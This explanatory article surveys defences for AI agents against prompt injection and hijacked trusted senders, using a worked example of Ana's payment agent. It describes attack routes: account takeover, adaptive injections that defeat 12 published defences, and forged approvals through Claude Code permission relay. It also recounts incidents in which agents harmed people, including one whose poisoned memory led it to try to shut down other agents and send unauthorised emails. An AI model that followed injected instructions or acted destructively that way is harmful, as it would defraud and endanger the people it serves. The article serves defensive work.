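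Newer methods look for text that the model is acting on, whether or not it looks malicious. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Guides the Agent?*, present AttnLocate, which uses the model's attention weights. These numbers show how strongly each word of output draws on each word of input. When the agent is about to call a tool, AttnLocate proceeds as follows:

1. It averages the attention weights within each layer of the model, then combines the layers, giving most weight to those about two thirds of the way up.
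2. It keeps only the weights that connect the tool call to outside text, such as tool descriptions and retrieved emails.
3. A small neural network scans these weights for a continuous passage that steered the call, much as an image detector finds the edges of an object.
4. AttnLocate looks up who supplied the passage and compares that source's authority with the authority the action requires. If the source has too little, it flags the call.

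Suppose a payment requires authority level 2, and Ana's policy gives Ben level 2 and the supplier level 0. If a sentence in the supplier's email steers the agent towards a payment, AttnLocate flags that sentence. If Ben forwards the email, AttnLocate can still flag the sentence if the software marks where the forwarded text begins. A sentence that Ben pastes into his own message gets level 2, and so does anything an intruder types in his account.

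Gao and colleagues tested AttnLocate on small open-weight models. On average it caught 93.4% of successful attacks, with a false-positive rate of 6.7%. The detection rate fell from 97% for inputs of up to 256 tokens to 86% for those over 2,048 tokens. An agent reading a whole email thread would soon exceed that length. AttnLocate also needs access to the model's internals, so Ana could run it on a model she hosts herself, but only the provider could run it on a commercial model.

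### Having the model list its instructions

IntentGuard gets similar information from the model's written reasoning. Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, designed it for models that reason in text before they answer. It works in three steps:

1. IntentGuard starts the model's reasoning with a sentence that leads it to list the instructions it means to follow. When the model is about to finish reasoning, IntentGuard makes it revise the list.
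2. It compares each listed instruction with the input, one stretch of text at a time, to find where the instruction came from.
3. If the instruction came from untrusted text, IntentGuard either asks the user to confirm it or removes the passage and runs the model again.

This avoids a common false alarm. A professor's email with homework instructions looks like a set of commands, but an agent that is only summarising the email doesn't intend to do the homework.

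Kang and colleagues tested IntentGuard on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, messaging, travel and banking tasks. In the strongest attack, a second language model kept rewriting the injection to get past the defence. IntentGuard reduced this attack's success rate from 72.3% to 9.2% with the model Qwen3-32B, and raised no false alarms on ordinary tasks.

The method depends on the model listing its instructions accurately and completely. In one analysis under attack, the model carried out 30.2% of the instructions in the test. It did not list more than a third of those, which amounted to 10.9% of all the instructions.

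Kang and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks require an agent to follow instructions in the data it reads, such as a to-do list in an email. They argue that the only secure way to allow this is for the user to label that data as trusted. Ana has to label Ben's messages as trusted if she wants her agent to follow his instructions, and IntentGuard then has no basis for flagging a payment request from his account.

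### Attackers who adapt to the detector

Tests with a fixed set of attacks tend to make a defence look better than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. Rassul and Rashid report that the attacks got past all 12, generally with success rates above 90%. One method used a language model to search for wording that worked, much like the rewriting attack on IntentGuard.

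IntentGuard's results are more convincing because it withstood an adaptive attack, although Kang and colleagues ran the attack themselves and had an interest in the outcome. Gao and colleagues don't report testing AttnLocate against an adaptive attack, so its 93.4% detection rate could fall considerably against an attacker who knows how it works.

An adaptive attacker usually needs many attempts. If they all come from Ben's account, a sender profile can add them to its running sum and raise an alert. But an attacker who knows which model and detector Ana uses can test attacks on a private copy and send her agent only the one that works.

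### Messages with no injection in them

A plainly worded payment request from Ben's account contains nothing for a detector of injected text to find. Ordinary phishing emails raise a similar problem, because they are written to deceive people and contain no instructions aimed at a model. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026), language models had to decide whether to follow the links in such emails. Their decisions depended heavily on the agent's standing instructions. GPT-4o-mini let through under 1% of the phishing emails when its instructions emphasised security and 97% when they emphasised efficiency.

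Litvak then told the models to check whether the sender's domain matched the domain of the link. The best setup caught 93.7% of phishing emails with a false-positive rate of 3.8%. But the detection rates of these defences fell by up to half when the attacker registered one domain and used it for both the sender and the link. The models' explanations usually cited the matching domains as evidence that the email was genuine.

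The check failed because the attacker controlled the only signal it relied on. Someone who takes over Ben's account also controls the sender's identity, so instructing the model more carefully to check the sender won't help.

### Learning the agent's normal tool use

Another approach is to monitor what the agent does. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) builds a monitor that learns which tools an agent normally calls, in what order and under what conditions. It reads these calls from the logs of a gateway between the agent and its tools, so it doesn't need the agent's instructions or reasoning.

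TraceAegis first arranges the agent's tools in levels by the order in which the agent uses them. It then splits past runs into short recurring sequences, and a language model summarises when each sequence is appropriate. In a clinic, for example, it might learn that the agent refers patients with knee or arm pain to orthopaedics. It flags a new run if the order of the calls is unfamiliar. If the order is familiar, it checks whether the conditions fit, and would flag a run in which the agent sent a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist.

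Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on two simulated agents, one for clinic referrals and one for company purchasing. Each had 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs made calls in an unfamiliar order, and the rest had a familiar order but something wrong in the content. With GPT-OSS-120B, TraceAegis found 291 of the 300 abnormal clinic runs. The same model found 233 without the learned rules.

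The published rates imply that Liu and colleagues tested on 300 of the normal clinic runs, and that TraceAegis wrongly flagged about 23 of them (nearly 8%), compared with about 6 for the model alone. With DeepSeek-V3, the false-positive rate was about 3%. At these rates, an organisation with 1,460 consequential requests a year would get roughly 50 to 110 false alarms.

TraceAegis also detected 132 of 140 runs with manipulated sequences (94.3%) in a technology company's internal security exercise. The testers attacked an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. In one case, they hid instructions in a configuration file that made the agent write its report before verifying the results.

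These rules describe the agent as a whole and don't distinguish between senders. Because the sales manager regularly exports the customer database, TraceAegis would also treat the export as normal when an intruder in Ben's account requests it. A developer could fix this by learning separate rules for each sender, but those rules would be a sender profile and would need the same history.

### Fake tools and planted credentials

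AgentShield, Rassul and Rashid's own system, sets traps for a hijacked agent. It checks each tool call before the tool runs, in three ways:

- It adds three fake tools to the agent's list, with descriptions that would attract an attacker but no legitimate use. Any call to one raises an alarm.
- It plants five fake credentials, including an administrator's password and a database login. An alarm sounds if one appears in an outgoing tool call.
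- It compares payment accounts, email domains and web addresses with lists of approved values.

Rassul and Rashid tested AgentShield on AgentDojo with four models and attacks in English, Kurdish, Arabic and a mix of English and Kurdish. They report that it caught 117 of 129 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini and all 125 on GPT-5-mini.

These counts don't fit the rest of the paper. The main test had 512 attack runs per model. A comparison with another defence also had 512 runs per model, and without any defence, about 51 attacks (10.0%) succeeded against GPT-4o-mini and none against GPT-5-mini. Rassul and Rashid may have defined success differently in the two tests, so the detection rates are hard to interpret.

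AgentShield raised no false alarms in 485 normal runs on GPT-4o-mini, which is encouraging. Rassul and Rashid calculate from this that the true false-alarm rate is below 0.8%, but the runs covered only 97 tasks, each run five times. If the repetitions add little new information, the true rate could be as high as about 3%.

AgentShield was also tested against attacks designed for an opponent who knew about the traps. It detected every attack that succeeded against GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5-mini refused all the attacks. On the two open-weight models, 7 of 41 successful attacks escaped detection. Some escaped because the model had put spaces in a bank account number, which stopped it from matching the approved list correctly. The others put stolen credentials in a field that AgentShield didn't check.

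Most of the alarms came from the lists of approved values, which raised 120 on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 15 from the fake tools. The lists are also the most useful part against an intruder in Ben's account, because a payment to an unapproved account triggers an alarm no matter who requests it. The planted credentials could help too, because if the intruder asks the agent to search the files for passwords and send them, the agent may include a fake one.

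Rassul and Rashid acknowledge that an attacker can avoid every trap by using ordinary tools with approved values, for example by having the agent email an approved contact. AgentShield would therefore also miss the theft of invoice lists through Ben's mailbox.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control restricts what a piece of data may influence, based on where it came from. The system labels each piece, and anything derived from several pieces gets the most restrictive of their labels. If the agent combines a trusted request with an untrusted web page, the result is labeled untrusted.

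Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use this method in FIDES, a research system from Microsoft:

1. When a tool returns data, FIDES labels each field. A calendar entry's time might be trusted and its description untrusted.
2. If a field is less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable. The model that plans the agent's actions sees the variable's name but not the text.
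3. If the planning model needs something from the hidden text, it can ask a second model that has no tools. It can limit the reply to a fixed form, such as yes or no, which leaves almost no room for an injected instruction.
4. Before a consequential action, ordinary program code checks the labels. It blocks the action if untrusted data influenced it in a way that the policy forbids.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), also separates planning from reading. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains, one model writes a short Python program that determines which tools the agent calls. Another model reads the untrusted data but can't change the program. CaMeL tracks which data each value depends on and checks its security policies whenever the program calls a tool. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces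 both systems to an earlier design, the Dual LLM pattern.

In the AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies switched on. Unlike a detector, FIDES doesn't have to recognise an attack, so rewording the attack doesn't help. However, the guarantee depends on correct labels and policies. FIDES also doesn't prevent harm that leaves the agent's actions unchanged, such as a false statement or phishing link in a summary.

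The protection makes the agent less useful. The ordinary agent completed 98.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks, while FIDES completed 52.5%. Many of these tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES blocks by design. FIDES did better with o1, a stronger reasoning model. CaMeL seems to reduce usefulness less. Rassul and Rashid report that it lowered task completion from 84% to 77%, but those figures come from a different test.

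### How a trusted sender's message gets its label

Costa and colleagues assume that the user's own messages are trusted. They note that a system could authenticate an email sender's address with DMARC and base trust on that. In their tests, they used a stricter rule that treated a field as untrusted in every email if any attack in the benchmark used that field, so the text of an email from a close colleague was as untrusted as a stranger's.

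This rule would protect Ana from an intruder in Ben's mailbox, but her agent could no longer act on Ben's instructions. It also caused FIDES to fail a task that required finding a password-reset link, because FIDES couldn't distinguish trusted senders from untrusted ones. Costa and colleagues suggest that a future version could return only links from trusted addresses.

CaMeL also labels inputs by provenance, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025). For a message, software can usually verify only which account sent it. If Ana's developer labels messages from Ben's account as trusted, messages from an intruder who takes over the account get the same label. The developer might also pass Ben's messages to the planning model as requests, since he is an authorised instructor. The intruder would then set the plan's goal, and separating planning from reading would offer no protection.

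Labels can still limit what the intruder obtains. FIDES can label data with a list of the people who may read it and block any message that would send it to someone else. If only Ana and the sales manager may read the customer database, the agent can't send it to Ben's address, no matter who asks. The invoice list remains exposed because Ben is allowed to read it.

### Lowering the label of an unusual message

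An anomaly score can make the label depend on the message as well as the account. Suppose Ana's agent pays an invoice only if the request is trusted. It initially trusts every message from Ben's account, but lowers the label to untrusted if the log likelihood ratio, which compares a hijacked account with a genuine sender, exceeds 7 bits:

| Message | Label from the account | Anomaly score | Final label | Result |
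|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben asks the agent to pay a regular supplier | Trusted | −2.0 bits | Trusted | The agent pays |
| An intruder in Ben's account changes a supplier's bank details and asks for payment | Trusted | +9.7 bits | Untrusted | The program blocks the payment |
| The supplier's own email asks for payment to a new account | Untrusted | Not needed | Untrusted | The program blocks the payment |

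The agent would have paid the intruder without the anomaly score. Because of the score, it treats Ben as a known correspondent for that message. It can still read the message and report its contents, but someone has to confirm the request before the agent pays, even if Ben did send it.

Costa and colleagues mention the opposite adjustment, raising a document's label to trusted after an injection classifier finds nothing wrong, but warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantees. Lowering a label is safer because a message keeps the label it would have had anyway if the anomaly score misses an attack, and a false alarm only delays a genuine message.

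The label still applies after the agent has processed the message. Suppose the agent copies the new account number into its notes, and a week later Ana asks it to pay the supplier. An alert about the original message would be easy to forget by then, but the number in the notes is still labeled untrusted, so the program blocks the payment. This works only if the agent's memory stores labels along with the text.

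FIDES's framework also allows a label that lists everyone who could have contributed to a piece of data. If Ben discovers that someone took over his account last month, Ana's agent could use these labels to find every note and supplier record that his messages had influenced. It could then stop relying on those notes and records until someone has checked them.

### The checks against each route

Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) caution in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* against directly comparing test results for defences that act at different points in an agent. Most of the attacks in these tests also came from outsiders who had planted text, so the results provide little evidence about compromised senders. The comparison below is therefore based on how each check works.

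| Route | Detector of injected text | Monitor of the agent's actions | Information-flow control | Sender profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account takeover | Finds little in a plainly worded request | Catches unapproved payment accounts and use of planted credentials; misses routine actions | Gives the intruder the sender's label, but can limit who receives data | Catches requests that are unusual for this sender |
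| Stolen, infected or newly linked device | Same as for account takeover | Same as for account takeover | Same as for account takeover | Catches unusual requests, and a new device if the platform reveals it |
| Breached or malicious service | Catches instructions in what should be data | Catches unfamiliar sequences of tool calls | Blocks consequential actions if the service's data is labelled untrusted | Strong, because services are repetitive |
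| Unwitting relay | Can catch the planted instruction, most reliably if the software marks forwarded text | Catches the resulting action if it is unusual for the agent | Blocks the action if forwarded text keeps its own label; pasted text gets the sender's | Catches a request the sender never makes, but may cast suspicion on an honest person |
| Hijacked agent of a contact | Catches injected instructions; misses plain requests | Catches actions outside the receiving agent's normal work | Works if the contact's agent may only supply information; fails if it may give instructions | Weak, because the agent's requests vary |

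## What the agent should do when a trusted sender looks suspicious

When a check flags a message from Ben's account, Ben probably sent it. In the earlier example, there was only about a 5% chance that an intruder sent the request for new bank details. Ben will stop using the agent if it refuses every flagged request, but detection is useless if the agent carries them all out. A graded response depends on both how unusual the message is and how much harm the requested action could do.

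### Four responses

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common kind of approval gate. The gate blocks forbidden actions, lets low-risk ones through, and passes everything else to a person. It classifies actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Ana's program can add the anomaly score, here the log likelihood ratio:

| Anomaly score | Action that is easy to undo | Consequential action |
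|---|---|---|
| Below 7 bits | Proceed | Proceed within preset limits |
| 7 to 14 bits | Proceed with reduced permissions | Hold and confirm |
| Above 14 bits, or outside evidence of a takeover | Hold and confirm | Block and alert |

With reduced permissions, the agent can read files and write drafts, but can't pay, delete or send anything. "Block and alert" means the program cancels the request, stops taking instructions from the account and notifies Ana.

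The 14-bit threshold comes from the assumed rate of five malicious messages in 73,000. At that rate, a message needs a likelihood ratio of about 14,600, or 14 bits, before an intruder is as likely as Ben to have sent it. Blocking at lower scores would mostly stop genuine requests.

Suppose a message from Ben's account asks the agent to replace the bank details of Keller, a supplier, and then pay Keller's invoice for €2,400:

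1. The request scores 9.7 bits and both actions are consequential, so the response is to hold and confirm.
2. The program stores the proposed tool calls and leaves Keller's record unchanged. It tells Ben's account only that the request is waiting for a check, because an intruder could use the reason to write a better request.
3. Ana calls Ben on a number she already had and reads him the amount and the new account number.
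4. If Ben says he didn't send the request, the program blocks his account and Ana starts the recovery.
5. If Ben confirms it, Ana also calls Keller on a number from an old invoice, because Ben may have forwarded a forged email in good faith.

If the user doesn't respond, the agent should keep the request on hold rather than proceed, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, advises that agents stop and escalate to a person when a situation is uncertain.

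If the same request came from a laptop linked to Ben's account that morning, and the new device added 5 bits, the score would be 14.7 bits and the program would block the request.

Ordinary code should apply these responses, since an injected instruction could make the model skip them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when the agent behaves unexpectedly, and say that agents must not be able to change their own privileges. A sender's anomaly score could trigger the same kind of restriction.

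### Why the second channel must be independent

Second-channel confirmation means checking a request with the sender through a channel that an attacker who controls the first account does not also control. Agents don't reliably choose such a channel themselves. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites two cases from the *Agents of Chaos* experiment. In one, two agents rightly distrusted an email, then asked their owner over Discord to confirm that it was genuine, though the owner's Discord account might itself have been compromised. In the other, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but both answers came from the stranger who had requested it.

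Some routes for checking with Ben only look separate from the one an intruder controls. An intruder with access to Ben's mailbox can read a code that the agent emails to him, and may be able to reset his chat password by email. The phone number in a suspicious message could be the intruder's own. If a thief has Ben's phone, a reply to the agent's text message doesn't show that Ben sent it.

According to Kodathala and colleagues, an approval protects an action only if an attacker who compromises the agent cannot produce the approval, and the approval applies to exactly the action that then runs. In this example, the intruder controls Ben's account instead of the agent, so Ana needs a route that neither this intruder nor a hijacked agent can use.

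European payment rules already impose the second condition on remote payments by people. The payer must see the amount and the payee, and the authentication code becomes invalid if either changes. Many agent frameworks don't tie an approval to the specific action approved. Kodathala and colleagues were able to test eight approval mechanisms for this, and four let someone change the action after a person had approved it.

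The description of an action also affected whether language models approved it. In one attack, the agent sent a report to the user's boss as requested but added a blind copy to another address. All fifteen models tested approved the email when given only the agent's own description, but refused it when given a list of recipients taken directly from the tool call. Across 23 attacks, details from the tool call raised the refusal rate from 30% to 98%.

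The models also refused 16% of harmless requests when they saw these details, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. No people took part, so the results don't show how carefully Ana would read the same information. They do suggest that she should read Ben the details from the stored tool call rather than the agent's summary.

### Permission relay in Claude Code

Some agents let users approve actions through the same chat account that sends the requests. When Claude Code needs permission to use a tool, it opens a dialog in the terminal and waits. A channel can opt in to permission relay, which also sends the prompt to the user's chat app:

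1. Claude Code creates a five-letter request ID and notifies the channel program.
2. The program sends the prompt and the ID to the chat app.
3. The user replies with yes or no and the ID.
4. The program passes the answer to Claude Code, which applies it if the ID matches an open request.

The terminal dialog stays open, and the first answer counts. An approval covers only that one tool call.

The ID shows which prompt an answer belongs to, but not who sent it. Anthropic warns that anyone who can reply through the channel can approve or deny tool use, and tells developers to offer relay only if their channel authenticates the sender. The channel authenticates senders with the same allowlist that Anthropic uses for ordinary messages, so an intruder in a listed account passes both checks.

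Suppose Ana controls a Claude Code session from a chat app, and an attacker links a laptop to her chat account. The attacker asks the agent to run a command that uploads her files. The permission prompt and its ID appear in the same chat, and the attacker replies yes from the same hijacked account. Ana may see the exchange on her phone, but the command could already have run by then.

An intruder in Ben's account could do the same if the channel program sends prompts to his chat. If the program sends them only to Ana, the intruder would have to guess the ID from about 9.8 million possibilities. A developer should therefore send prompts only to the owner, preferably in a different app from the one that carries the requests.

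The consent dialogs that ask whether to trust a project or use a new MCP server appear only in the local terminal, so an attacker who hijacks a chat account can't answer them. But relay does cover shell commands and file edits, which can do serious damage on their own.

Recent versions of Claude Code make the relayed text harder to manipulate. They neutralise invisible characters, and if a command is too long to send in full, they show its beginning and end. This helps an honest user understand the prompt but doesn't stop an intruder from approving it. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes a similar feature that forwards approval prompts to chat channels.

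### Call-backs, passkeys and second approvers

Ana could confirm Ben's request in three ways. She could call him on a number she already had. She could ask him to approve it with a passkey, a cryptographic key that his phone or a small hardware device uses to sign the request. Or she could require a colleague's approval. Each method fails against different kinds of compromise:

| What has happened | Call-back to a known number | Passkey or hardware key | Second person |
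|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder has Ben's password or session token | Works | Works unless the intruder can register a new key | Works only if the colleague questions the request |
| An intruder has linked a device to Ben's chat account | Works | Works | Works only if the colleague questions the request |
| A thief has Ben's phone and can unlock it | Fails unless Ana notices that it isn't Ben | Fails if the key is on the phone | Works only if the colleague questions the request |
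| Malware controls Ben's laptop | Works | Fails if Ben relies on the laptop's screen to see what he is signing | Works only if the colleague questions the request |
| A forged invoice has deceived Ben | Fails if Ana calls only Ben | Fails | Works if the colleague checks with the supplier |
| Ben is dishonest | Fails | Fails | Works unless the colleague is also involved |

A second person is a weak check on identity. In Barracuda's staged fraud, the finance team was that second person, and it paid because the request seemed to come from the CEO. A colleague adds more protection when Ben is dishonest or deceived, if the colleague checks the evidence rather than just trusting Ben's name.

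The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and adding a person's approval when the stakes are high. But agents that read the same message from Ben's account could all make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence of who sent it.

Passkeys suit frequent approvals because Ben can respond in seconds. The weakest point is registration, where Kodathala and colleagues describe an attack in which a compromised agent registers its own passkey for a user who doesn't have one yet, then approves its own actions. Their system prevents this by requiring a one-time token sent to the user through a separate channel. Ana could register Ben's key in person.

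A passkey also doesn't display what it signs, so Ben relies on the page that shows him the request. A separate phone should matter most when the attacker controls the computer's display, but Kodathala and colleagues didn't test that case. They found that confirmation on the agent's own computer worked as well as confirmation on a phone in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons, and attributed the other three to a different feature.

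For new bank details, calling the supplier is the most useful of these checks because it can expose a false account number even when Ben's account is secure. This check fails if an attacker has taken over the supplier's phone number or someone at the supplier is part of the fraud.

### Approval fatigue

These checks depend on people paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that approval fatigue sets in when people answer so many prompts that they stop looking closely at what they approve.

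Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

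Fatigue can't explain all of this, because the testers missed five out of six dangerous commands even near the start. They were also in a test environment, where they had less to lose than in their own projects. Anthropic used the study to promote its auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of the individual prompts. People may look more carefully when they are asked less often and about a whole task, but they may also reject a plan because they would do the work differently.

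Poor confirmation prompts also cause damage in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the confirmation prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

An attacker can also exploit fatigue by sending requests until someone approves one. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, this always worked when there were no limits on approval requests. It still worked 45% to 60% of the time when the system allowed one open prompt per session and locked the requester out after three refusals. The researchers assumed how likely the simulated approver was to overlook suspicious details, so real people could do better or worse. None of the seven agent frameworks they could test for flooding limited the number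 of requests within a run.

With the graded response, Ana's organisation would have two or three checks a week, few enough for someone to make a phone call each time.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (May 2026) concluded that only risk-adaptive screening promised both low user fatigue and high security, and that no product had adopted it. Auto mode, which Anthropic made the default for most individual and team users in August, comes close to this approach. It lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. When it blocks an action, the agent finds a safer way or asks the user. Anthropic tested it on dangerous commands and injected text, but not on requests from a hijacked sender.

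### Limits set in advance

Some attacks will get past both the detector and the people, so the owner should decide beforehand how much harm a compromised sender can do. By default, such a sender may be able to make the agent do anything it is capable of. According to OpenClaw, when several people can message an agent with tools, each of them can direct it to use the same permissions. Keeping their conversations separate protects their privacy but doesn't restrict what each can have the agent do.

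Per-sender permissions limit what the agent will do for each sender. Ana could let Ben's account request payments to existing suppliers but not deletions or exports of the customer database. The program that runs the tools should check the sender's permissions before every call. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an attack that works because the system checks permissions only at startup and keeps relying on that result.

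The same guidance gives the example of a procurement agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one minor tool can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because the trusted agent carried out every step. The agencies recommend giving an agent only the privileges its task requires and using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive work. By that standard, Ana's agent should not pay invoices. It could prepare the payments for her to approve. OpenClaw recommends a similar arrangement for an agent with access to personal messages, in which the agent drafts each message and the owner approves it before it is sent.

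If Ana does let the agent pay, a spending cap limits the loss:

maximum loss = cap per period × number of periods before discovery

Suppose the program allows payments totalling €5,000 a week to accounts that the organisation first paid less than 30 days ago. If nobody notices the takeover for three weeks, an intruder can send at most €15,000 to such accounts. The cap must apply to the total because an intruder could otherwise split a large payment into small ones. Kodathala and colleagues found that the reference software for AP2, Google's protocol for payments by agents, let through two payments that were each within the budget but together exceeded it, unless the developer had added code to keep a running total. Their own system requires a new approval after five actions or $200 within ten minutes.

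A delay on first-time payees gives people time to discover the fraud. The program could tell Ana about a payment to a new account immediately, then wait two days before sending it. A notice to Ben's mailbox is not enough, since the intruder can delete it or create a rule that hides it, as Barracuda's testers did. Genuine new suppliers also have to wait, but Ana can release a payment early after calling them.

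The agent should also have its own accounts. OpenClaw recommends a separate email address, phone number and GitHub account in most cases, because this limits the damage and lets the owner revoke the agent's access without affecting personal accounts. Ana could give the agent a bank account with only enough money for the month's invoices.

Maiti went further with the nine healthcare agents by keeping their passwords and access keys in a separate program, the credential proxy, which adds them to the agents' requests. A hijacked agent therefore can't reveal them. The proxy also limits the rate, size and destinations of requests, and network rules block connections to destinations an agent doesn't need. An intruder could still misuse permitted services through the agent, but couldn't take the keys and use them elsewhere.

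### Recovery after a compromise

If Ben says he didn't send the request, Ana should assume that the intruder has been active for some time. OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* is a checklist for owners whose own gateway or channel account may be compromised. It tells them to contain the attack, replace credentials and then audit what happened. The same order works for a compromised sender:

1. **Stop access.** Ana removes Ben's account from the allowlist, cancels its pending requests and withdraws any standing approvals. If the agent itself may be compromised, she stops it too. Ben ends all sessions on his account, changes his password, removes unfamiliar linked devices and deletes inbox rules he didn't create.
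2. **Replace credentials.** Ben's provider or employer revokes the tokens that give applications access to his account. Ana replaces any password or token that the agent could have revealed, including those for its chat accounts and model provider.
3. **Review the agent's actions.** Ana goes through everything the agent did for Ben's account since the earliest likely date of the takeover, and not only the flagged requests. She looks for payments, messages, new payees, scheduled tasks and changed settings, and calls the bank at once about any fraudulent payment.
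4. **Clean the agent's memory.** She removes whatever the intruder's messages added or changed.
5. **Re-admit Ben.** She pairs his account again after a fresh check of his identity.

The review needs logs that the intruder couldn't have changed through the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend running agents without write access to logs. If it's unclear when the takeover began, Ana should start from the earliest plausible date, because missing a fraudulent payment would be much worse than reviewing a few extra days of logs.

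OpenClaw's checklist doesn't mention memory, although an intruder's instructions can remain there after Ana has removed the account. According to Maiti, OpenClaw agents load files containing their operating instructions and user profile on every turn, and can edit those files. Maiti recounts another case from *Agents of Chaos*, in which an outsider persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution". The agent's memory file linked to the text, which was in an online document that outsiders could edit. The outsider later added malicious instructions there, disguised as holidays. The agent then tried to shut down other agents, remove people from the Discord server and send unauthorised emails.

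A search of that agent's memory for suspicious text could have found only a link. It is safer to restore the memory from a copy made before the takeover and add back later entries only after checking them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping earlier versions so that the owner can roll an agent back. If the program stores information-flow labels, she can use them to help find other affected records.

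When Ben is ready to return, Ana should arrange the new pairing by phone or in person, because a request from his account doesn't prove that he is back in control. He should check his linked devices again before she approves the code. If the intruder's laptop is still linked, it will share Ben's user ID, and the new pairing will let the intruder back in.

The program should also restore Ben's profile from before the takeover. Ana can keep his permissions reduced for the first few weeks in case the intruder still has access that nobody has found.

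If Ben forwarded the injected text unknowingly, his account is secure and he doesn't need to replace any credentials. Ana should still clean the agent's memory and review what it did with the text. Ben should find out who sent it to him, because that person's account may be the compromised one.
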